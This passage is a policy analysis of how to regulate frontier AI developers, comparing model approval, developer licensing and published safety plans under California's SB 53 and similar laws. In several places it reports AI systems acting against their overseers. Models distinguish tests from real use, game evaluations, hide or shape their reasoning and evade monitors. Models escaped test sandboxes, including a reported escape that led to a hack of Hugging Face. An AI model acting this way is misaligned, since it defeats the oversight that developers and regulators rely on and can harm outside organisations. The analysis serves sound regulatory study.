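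The current approach is also beginning to cover how companies manage safety. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors can examine a company's procedures as well as its models, but if they do not know what the government considers safe enough, they will have the same difficulty as the developer.

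A new statute might not fix this immediately. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the safety standards were among the delayed measures, the Secretary would decide case by case until then, much as officials do now, though with clearer legal authority. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave the government in this position for longer, because it includes a power to block models but no binding standards for when to use it.

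Model approval would also require CAISI to have the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Commenting on one blueprint for a release gate, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says the gate would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. The small number of developers therefore makes model approval more practical, as it does licensing based on reviewing their plans.

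### Whether a test can serve as a pass mark

The choice between approving each model and licensing developers based on their management depends above all on how well officials can measure a model's danger. If they could measure it as easily as the temperature of a beef patty, they would have little reason to study the developer's management. A test used to approve models has to give about the same result whoever runs it, and that result has to predict harm outside the test.

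Tests for dangerous capabilities are much better at proving danger than at ruling it out. If testers get a model to break into a well-defended network, they know it can do so. If the model fails, it may be harmless, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. Tests can therefore sometimes provide the evidence of danger that the government needs to block a model, but tests alone rarely provide enough grounds for thinking a model is safe enough to approve. The MONITOR Act thus needs better tests to work than a bill that only lets the government block models.

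Hacking is probably the easiest capability to test, because an attack on software either works or fails. Anthropic found its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview convincing enough to keep the model from the public. Biological weapons capability is harder to test, because testers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. They use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and have to estimate how well these predict success with a real pathogen.

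Testers can also measure safeguards by attacking them and recording how much effort it takes to get through. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did this for two models released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the other's. A regulator could turn this into a standard by requiring safeguards to withstand expert attack for a set number of hours. The standard would need regular updates, since others may quickly copy an attack that took an expert a day to find.

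A separate problem is who runs the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That is a good reason for government testing, and a law could fix the problem fairly quickly, though changing who runs a test would not correct one that gives wrong results.

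Choosing the threshold for approval is also difficult. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

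The draft's numbers are precise, but no test measures how many deaths a model would cause. Someone would have to argue from how the model behaved in testing to what people might do with it after release. That argument would be much more like a safety case than a measurement, and a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about it.

### Models that behave differently under test

Behaviour is harder to measure than capability. A regulator might want to know whether a model will deceive its users or resist shutdown, as well as whether it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a behavioural standard and still be dangerous.

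Testers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write out while solving a problem. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a tester can catch it even when the final answer shows no sign of cheating. But this method is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so.

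The Institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The models were following instructions and the sandboxes were weak, so this is evidence of what models can do, not of what they would do unprompted. It is still a problem for setting a pass mark for behaviour, because the Institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A standard that relied on reading a model's reasoning could become less reliable with each new generation of models, even if every model kept passing.

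A test before release can also come too late. The Office of Rep. Lieu says that an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, escaped its testing sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this. Even the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment might not have helped, since the model escaped from a test environment. Somebody has to secure the sandbox before the test begins, which is a matter of management.

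Bad tests are also a problem for management-based licensing, because a developer's plan relies on many of the same tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, the plan will be wrong as well. The advantage of a plan is that it can include precautions that do not depend on the tests being right, such as strict limits on who can use a new model, a gradual release, or someone with the authority to shut the model down. A government standard could require these too, but the government would then be regulating how the developer works as well as what the model does.

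### Tests as a check on the plan

A test can be useful without being accurate enough to decide everything, which gives supporters of government standards a good reply to the problem of measurement. For example, under the Salmonella standard that the USDA added to its HACCP rule, a ground beef plant passed if no more than 5 of 53 samples were positive.

That limit could show that a plant's controls were not working well enough, but not that any particular pack of beef was safe, since a plant could pass with several contaminated samples. A plant that failed one set of tests had to take action, and if it failed the next set, it had to reassess its HACCP plan. After a third failure in a row, the USDA would suspend inspection, which closes a plant because it cannot legally sell uninspected meat. NACMCF's advice against relying on bacterial tests concerned a plant's day-to-day control of production,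 but over a longer period the government can take enough samples to find a plant that is doing badly.

A similar arrangement could work for frontier AI. A developer would test its own models and decide what safeguards they needed, and government evaluators would run separate tests. If the evaluators found a dangerous capability, the developer would have to work out how it had missed the capability, correct its plan and hold the model back in the meantime. The evaluators' tests would only need to be good enough to expose a serious mistake some of the time, even if they could not certify a model as safe.

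Congress would have to give the regulator clear authority to act on test results. In 2001, a court ruled against the Salmonella standard because the statute required proof of insanitary conditions in the plant, and a failed test did not provide it. The court reasoned that raw meat can already carry Salmonella when it arrives. An AI developer could similarly argue that a bad result reflected an unusual test rather than a failure in its safety practices. A statute could avoid that dispute by making a bad result sufficient grounds to hold back a model.

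The comparison with meat inspection has limits. The USDA could let a plant fail twice before threatening to close it, but a regulator worried about catastrophe would have to act on the first serious failure. Government tests could catch a danger that a developer had overlooked or hidden. Unlike salmonella, though, a model might behave well only when it detected a test, and then both the developer and the government might miss the danger.

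## The case for published safety plans without a licence

A management-based licence or a system of model approval lets the government stop a developer before any harm has occurred. Many people who favour regulating frontier AI think it is too early to give officials that power. They would require developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks, and would penalise a developer that broke its own rules or misled the public about them. But developers would not need permission to train or release a model.

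California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier AI developers to write safety plans, implement them and publish them. These laws are therefore management-based regulation without prior approval.

### The objections to licensing

Worries about competition have been part of the licensing debate from the start. In the summer of 2023 Toner and Fist, researchers at two Washington think tanks, held workshops with academics, civil society groups and people from industry on regulating frontier AI. They warned in their write-up that powerful incumbents could capture the regulator.

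A new licensing agency would have few experts of its own, so it would learn about good safety practice mostly from the companies that already had some. Its conditions would probably resemble what those companies did anyway. A newcomer with a different and perhaps better method would have to convince officials who had never seen it work, and pay its staff with nothing to sell until they approved it.

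The objection is weaker if it is only about the cost of paperwork. Toner and Fist put the cost of training the largest models of 2023 at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that can raise that much can afford to write a safety plan. Delay and official discretion are harder to budget for. A licensing law could exempt smaller companies, but the exemption might shrink by accident. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold that catches only frontier models today will soon catch models from much smaller firms, because the frontier keeps moving.

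Toner and Fist also expect heavy requirements to encourage evasion. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers break large transactions into smaller ones. A developer facing a strict licence could similarly look for a way to build its system that the law did not cover.

A second complaint is that licences would slow releases. Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and that some of these changes are more like bug fixes than new products. If an official had to approve each fix, users would have the faulty version for longer. This is a good objection to approving models one by one, but a much weaker one to licensing the company, because the licence holder could release updates under a plan that the regulator had already accepted. The first application and any major change to the plan would still be slow.

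The third objection is that nobody yet knows what good practice is. Toner and Fist thought licences to train models, prescribed tests and mandatory safeguards were all premature, because best practice was still developing and agencies lacked expertise. Three years later, John Bailey made a similar argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

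Unlike prescriptive rules, a management-based licence need not require any particular method, but it could still freeze practice indirectly. An official who has accepted three plans with the same structure will find it easier to accept a fourth like them, and a developer that wants to change its approach halfway through may decide that seeking approval is too much trouble. How much this matters depends on the regulator's habits, which are hard to predict because the agency does not exist.

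### Learning before regulating

Supporters also favour starting with disclosure because it could produce the knowledge that stricter rules would need. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets them act now and should improve their later decisions.

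Toner and Fist proposed a similar approach, starting with a registry of frontier models. Developers would tell the government about their models' size, performance, test results and risk management, and the agency running the registry would gain expertise over time. Developers would first report whichever safety tests they ran, and officials would later turn the useful ones into requirements. Stronger regulation, possibly including licences, could follow.

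The case for published safety plans without a licence is often about timing. Singer and colleagues say that California's law should not be the last stage of American AI regulation, and Toner and Fist thought mandatory assessments could be valuable once the methods were ready. A supporter of licensing can accept this argument and reply that, after three years of rapid progress, the time for preparation is over.

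Several contributors to the Carnegie study now work for organisations with a stake in the subject. One has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Newsom then signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025), it omitted the most controversial parts of SB 1047, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely.

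California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law should cover some models that would fall below the threshold if only the first training run counted. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

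A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

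The framework must cover ten topics. The developer must describe how it decides that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also address other topics, including outside assessment, protection of model files, internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight.

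The capability thresholds serve the same purpose as the critical limits in a HACCP plan, but SB 53 does not require them to have a scientific basis. The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, but it does not make anyone responsible for judging whether they are set at the right level. The developer publishes its framework on its own website rather than submitting it, so the law does not require any official to read it.

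Officials do receive some other documents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for models in internal use. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They publish a report with each new model, and large developers' reports include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

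Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and tell the truth about their risks, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same gap.

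### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes their framework requirements as identical, which is nearly right. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, so a vague framework might be slightly easier to challenge in New York. The Act also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

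The more important difference is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and charging large developers for the office's costs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can also make rules. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions in that state's law, but only the legislature can make them.

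New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement is much closer to Toner and Fist's registry than to a licence, except that developers register instead of models. The law lists the statement's contents as names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office can ask for further information, but the right to operate does not depend on the quality of the developer's safety plan.

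Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar filing requirement and added a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state to require one. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the developer to make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

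The Illinois audit covers whether a developer complies with its own safety plan. The auditor should report a developer that ignores a threshold it set, but has no duty to object if the threshold was far too high to begin with, so developers remain free to make weak commitments.

The three laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a national standard in practice, since developers will not avoid all three states.

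The European Union has a stricter version. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. One way to do this is to follow the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs must write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. A company that does not sign must comply with the Act another way. The AI Office receives the full framework, but the public may see only a summary.

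Unlike the American states, the Commission can judge whether a developer's measures are good enough. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require stronger safeguards and, in serious cases, restrict or recall the model. The Act scheduled the Commission's power to fine these companies to begin in August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
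|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Over 10^26 training operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, normally those above 10^25 training operations |
| Contents of the plan | Ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use | Same topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics | Risk identification and analysis, limits on acceptable risk, safeguards, security, responsibilities |
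| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Who reads it? | The public; no official has to | The public; a new state office runs the law | The public and a yearly auditor | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
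| Does anyone judge its adequacy? | No | No, unless the office's rules provide for it | No; the auditor checks compliance | The Commission can |

### What happened in the first year

Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force during 2026, so the American record is limited to eleven months in one state, and the law did not cover the biggest event of that period.

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, which led to the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53. The state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI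 chose to reveal it.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A hack that only compromises data will usually not meet any of these three definitions. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Officials might have tried to fit the escape into this category, but they would have needed evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI and not merely broken out.

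New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws will probably miss a similar hack as well.

In its first year, SB 53 did not require a developer to report one of the most informative safety failures on record. This is a bigger problem for the disclosure approach than it would be for a licence, because the case for SB 53 rests largely on the evidence it should produce. A licensing authority would have other ways to learn about a developer, starting with the application. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

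They describe the approach as empowering public bodies to verify what companies claim, but SB 53 sets up no inspections or audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

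If enforcement relies on whistleblowers, it matters whom the law protects. Its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed a broken promise would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Employees who qualify have a fairly strong position. They can sue a developer for retaliation, and once they show that their report contributed to it, the developer has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

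It is too early to judge much else. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any. The Hugging Face case led to no penalty because, as Constantin notes, it also fell outside the enforcement rules.

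Around the start of December, California's Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill that would put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). California, which pioneered disclosure, may therefore move beyond it before anyone has seen the summary of the first year's figures.

### What the developers are asking for

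OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after the hack, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and improve security throughout development.

OpenAI would define those incidents as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face hack well but fits other dangerous behaviour badly, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research or hiding a copy of itself on the developer's computers. OpenAI's changes would extend the planning duty to an earlier stage, but the developer would still write the plan and nobody would have to approve it.

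Anthropic's draft federal bill goes further in principle because it would let the government block a model. Its threshold for blocking uses the same figures as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. California uses those figures to determine which dangers a developer has to plan for, and a developer can plan for a disaster without proving that it would happen. Under the federal bill, officials would have to show that the threatened harm would be that large, so a threshold that makes sense for planning could be very hard to meet in a dispute over a release.

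OpenAI's request would leave developers free to release whatever their own plans allow, while Anthropic's draft would give the government the final say, but only in extreme cases. Neither would normally require developers to get permission to do business.

### Voluntary certification by private bodies

Ball's 2025 paper proposes a different alternative to a government licence. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that took part and met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

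Ball wants several certifiers to compete, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He doubts that traditional regulators and standards bodies can adapt quickly enough, and takes no view on which method of oversight would work best. The certifiers would examine the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. He adds that some kind of intermediary could help developers share safety information, since antitrust law may make them reluctant to share it directly.

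Under this proposal, a certifier has to decide whether the developer's precautions are good enough, whereas SB 53 leaves that question to the developer. In that respect the proposal is more demanding than the state laws, but it is also less demanding because a developer that expects to fail can choose not to seek certification.

The scheme depends on developers fearing lawsuits. Protection from those lawsuits is worth little if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what users do, and few companies will seek it. If courts often do, the protection is valuable, but people harmed by a certified company's model lose a possible source of compensation. Either way, the incentive does not apply to every danger. OpenAI was testing the models that hacked Hugging Face, and no customer was misusing them, so the scheme would not have offered OpenAI protection for that kind of accident.

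Competition among certifiers could also lower standards, because a developer may choose the most lenient one. Ball recognises this risk and includes safeguards against it, the most obvious being the government's power to decide who may certify. But to use that power well, officials would have to recognise a lax certifier, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme is meant to make unnecessary.

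### Whether developers set their own standard

Critics of all these laws argue that when a company writes its own safety plan, it also sets its own standard. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", not verified compliance or proof that a developer can do what it describes.

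Before California's SB 53, a developer could publish a safety framework and quietly ignore it. Now the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to follow its framework or makes misleading statements about its compliance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so rivals, journalists and legislators can see when a company lowers its standards.

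A developer can still lower the standards in its framework. If a safeguard might delay a release, the developer can legally rewrite the framework and justify the change afterwards. The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a specific promise is much easier to break than a promise to take appropriate steps.

Supporters can reply that developers must still meet the standards in other laws. A clause in SB 53 makes its duties additional to those in other laws, and the New York and Illinois laws have similar clauses. Someone harmed by a model could still sue for negligence, and the developer could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed its own weak plan. A published framework might help the claimant, who could compare it with what other developers promised. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary harms but a poor one for a catastrophe, where the damage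 could exceed what the company could pay.

A law can set a minimum standard without requiring a licence. Illinois could tell its auditors to judge whether a developer's thresholds are defensible, as well as whether the developer respected them. New York's office might be able to use its rules to make frameworks more specific. In the EU, the Commission can already find a developer's safeguards inadequate and order it to improve them. It is therefore fair to criticise the current state laws for letting developers set their own standard, but this does not show that developers need a licence.

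Even the EU code does not require advance approval. A developer can deliver its report on a new model on the day it puts the model on sale, so people may be using the model while the AI Office is still reading the report.

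## Why a firm may plan on paper only

A duty to plan reduces risk only if planning changes what the company does, and sceptics doubt that it will. A company can write an impressive plan and carry on as before. It also has a reason to avoid an honest analysis if that analysis might reveal an expensive problem. Coglianese and Lazer broadly favour management-based regulation, but their model of how a firm responds to it provides the sceptics' most precise argument.

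### A model with two decisions

In the model, a firm first decides whether to plan. If it plans, it learns what carrying out the plan would gain or cost it, and then decides whether to go ahead. Its choices depend on five quantities:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the firm knows from the start.
- M is the payoff to the firm from carrying out the plan. It can be negative, and the firm learns it only by planning.
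- E(M) is the expected value of M, meaning the average payoff the firm anticipates before it plans.
- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not carrying out the plan.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a firm has a one-in-five chance of paying a $1 billion fine, its expected penalty is $200 million.

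With no rule, a firm simply drops any plan that would lose it money, so only the gains count towards E(M). Once a regulator can force the firm to act on what it finds, the possible losses count too. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four scenarios:

- In scenario A, planning is worth its cost and the plan is worth carrying out, so no duty is necessary. The European Union's voluntary scheme for environmental management assumes that many firms are in this position, though some may join only for the publicity.
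- In scenario B, planning costs more than the firm expects to gain from it, but the plan will pay off once it exists. A planning duty is enough. The Massachusetts toxics law relies on this assumption.
- In scenario C, the firm expects to gain from planning and does so unprompted, but then finds that carrying out the plan would cost it money. The government needs an implementation duty.
- In scenario D, neither planning nor carrying out the plan is in the firm's interest, so the government needs both duties. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common scenario, and they put food safety here.

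The regulator's job is much easier in scenario B than in C or D. In B, an official can check that the firm made a real effort, for example by hiring trained people to study its hazards, and then rely on the firm's self-interest. In C and D, the official must be able to examine the firm's data, judge whether the plan fits the data, and check that the firm carries out the plan.

### A worked example

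Suppose a frontier AI developer is considering a $10 million risk analysis of its next model. The analysis has a 20% chance of finding a change that saves $100 million, such as a cheaper way to run the model. It also has a 20% chance of finding a hazard that costs $150 million to fix, perhaps because the developer would have to delay the release. Otherwise it finds nothing. These figures are invented, and the $150 million is net of anything the developer would gain from the fix.

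With no rule, the developer would ignore a hazard if it found one. It would still plan, because the analysis costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of saving $100 million. The expected saving is $20 million, which leaves an expected net gain of $10 million. If the developer finds the hazard, it is in scenario C.

Now suppose the government imposes an implementation duty and P2 is $200 million. A developer that found the hazard would fix it, because the $150 million repair costs less than the penalty. The developer can foresee this before it plans, and the 20% chance of needing the repair lowers the value of planning by $30 million, to 20 − 30 − 10, or −$20 million. The developer will not plan unless P1 exceeds $20 million. If it does not plan, nobody finds the hazard, the developer loses the chance of a saving, and the implementation duty has moved it from scenario C to scenario D.

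If P2 is only $60 million, the developer would rather pay the penalty than fix the hazard. Planning is then worth 20 − 12 − 10, or −$2 million. A P1 of just over $2 million would get the developer to plan, but the hazard would remain.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below the $150 million at which fixing the hazard would become cheaper than leaving it. Suppose that leaving the hazard would break the developer's safety framework, and that the state was certain to detect this single violation. Planning would still be worth $9.8 million, so the developer would plan, find the hazard and leave it. Further violations and bad publicity would add to the cost of leaving it, but the total would have to reach that threshold before fixing it became cheaper.

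### Not looking, and hiding what turns up

A developer can also plan selectively. Suppose it could spend $5 million analysing only how to save money. That would be worth $15 million, more than any option so far, and might satisfy a loosely worded planning duty. Coglianese and Lazer expect that where the regulator cannot evaluate the planning itself, firms will tend to produce plans that minimise their own costs.

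A developer can also do the full analysis and leave the hazard out of the plan. Suppose the fine for ignoring a hazard is $1 billion, and the developer has a 20% chance of paying it if the hazard is in the plan but only a 4% chance if it is not. Hiding the hazard then has an expected cost of $40 million, much less than fixing it. Planning is worth 20 − 8 − 10, or $2 million, so the developer plans even if P1 is zero. An official checking whether the developer was following its written plan would find nothing wrong, because the plan omits the hazard.

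Planning on paper only is a serious problem for management-based regulation, because the main argument for such regulation is that firms know more about their hazards than the government does. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that the hazards only a firm's own experts could find are often the easiest for it to hide. They cite a critic of HACCP who warned that food plants have little reason not to falsify records unless someone who knows what happened on the production line is protected or rewarded for speaking up. They also conclude that a duty to implement plans cannot work alone. At a minimum, the law must make the firm's planning visible to the regulator.

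Some governments have tried to encourage honest internal environmental audits by assuring firms that they will generally not use the audits against them. A similar promise might encourage AI developers to write down what they find. But if developers still had to pay to fix each hazard they found, the one in the example would still be $20 million better off not looking.

### Compliance as a symbol

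This model assumes that the firm makes a calculated choice. Sociologists who study how organisations respond to law describe a less deliberate process, in which organisations set up offices and procedures to show that they take the law seriously, and the people involved may sincerely believe that this is what compliance means.

Much of this research concerns American civil rights law. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) studied the personnel practices of 52 organisations. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made it harder for employers to treat staff arbitrarily and still appear legitimate, which encouraged them to adopt formal procedures. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. So employers had to work out what the term meant and measure their own compliance, according to a summary of her later work in Talking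 About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. Developers would face much the same task under an AI law that required "acceptable" risk.

Many of the resulting structures did little. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews studies of employers that created equal opportunity offices without giving them real authority, or adopted anti-discrimination policies that barely affected daily practice. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that such structures nonetheless became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and then among judges, who increasingly deferred to them as evidence of compliance.

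Krieger and her co-authors then examined whether this deference was associated with case outcomes. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal district and appeals court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and procedures. A judge "deferred" to one of these structures by using it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously asking whether it worked. Judges deferred to these structures about as often as they scrutinised them. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, especially if the judge was liberal.

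In one case, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's anti-harassment policy required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

The study doesn't prove that deference caused employers to win, because a judge who already favoured the employer might have mentioned the policy as an extra reason. The researchers allowed for the judge's politics, the legal claims and the kind of plaintiff, but they could assess the strength of each case only from what the judge wrote. Judges are also generalists, whereas an AI regulator could hire specialists. But even a specialist with a deadline might find it easier to confirm that a developer has a safety committee than to find out whether the committee has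 ever stopped anything.

Power makes a broader version of the critique in *The Audit Society*, which describes how auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, starting in the early 1980s. He argues that audits often move mistrust elsewhere without resolving it, and can become rituals that comfort the people who rely on them. His argument covers a whole society, so it is more useful as a warning about AI audits than as a prediction about any particular one.

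### Safety cards filled in at home

The evidence closest to management-based regulation comes from mining. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 mines belonging to two Australian companies. They interviewed 151 people at the mines and 12 corporate managers, and examined the companies' safety statistics and audits.

One of the companies, called Minerals Inc in the study, had a detailed safety management system that applied to all its mines, and its leaders were committed to it. Its overall safety record had improved. Yet among five of its mines, the worst performed twice as badly as the best, a gap that the shared system could not explain. The three low-ranked mines differed from the others in having intense mistrust between workers and managers, and middle managers who did not take the system seriously. Some workers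 did not report incidents because they feared they would "get nailed for something".

At one mine, workers had to fill in a written safety analysis card at the start of each shift and before each new job. They readily admitted that they often took a week's worth of cards home and completed them in advance. They also said managers had not set aside time for the cards and were angry with anyone who stopped work to fill one in. An auditor who checked the paperwork might have found a complete set of cards.

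The miners' shortcuts show how planning can end up existing only on paper even if no senior executive intends it. The head of an AI company may want careful risk assessments, but a team rushing to meet a release date may copy most of the last assessment into the next one. A regulator who spoke only to senior executives could easily miss this.

The safest mines had managers who consulted workers, answered their complaints and involved them in designing safety measures. One manager had shut down his mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. But with only 13 mines, it is hard to know how much of the difference in safety was due to trust. A good safety record may make workers trust their managers. Australian mining also has a bitter history of strikes and fatal disasters that AI companies do not share.

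Gunningham and Sinclair think detailed central rules would suit such varied mines even less, so they do not recommend returning to them. They conclude that management systems work well only in a workplace that supports them. A law that requires such a system cannot make people trust their managers.

Tougher penalties do not necessarily help either. After a mining disaster in New South Wales, political pressure led the mines inspectorate to replace advice and persuasion with a much tougher approach based on deterrence. *Regulation and the role of trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) found that the old approach could let the industry capture the inspectorate, but that the new one could be just as counterproductive. In the two-stage model, a higher penalty always makes a firm more willing to fix a hazard that the regulator knows about. In practice, it may also make people less willing to talk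 to the regulator, which reduces the chance of detection and therefore the expected penalty.

### How planning can change a reluctant firm

One reply from defenders of management-based regulation is that managers often do not know what planning would find. In the worked example, suppose managers wrongly believe the chance of a $100 million saving is 5% instead of 20%. With no rule, they do not plan, because they expect planning to lose $5 million when its expected value is actually a gain of $10 million. A planning duty with a modest penalty would make the company better off. If the managers had the odds right and planning cost more than its expected savings, the duty would leave the company worse off on average, even if planning sometimes found a profitable change.

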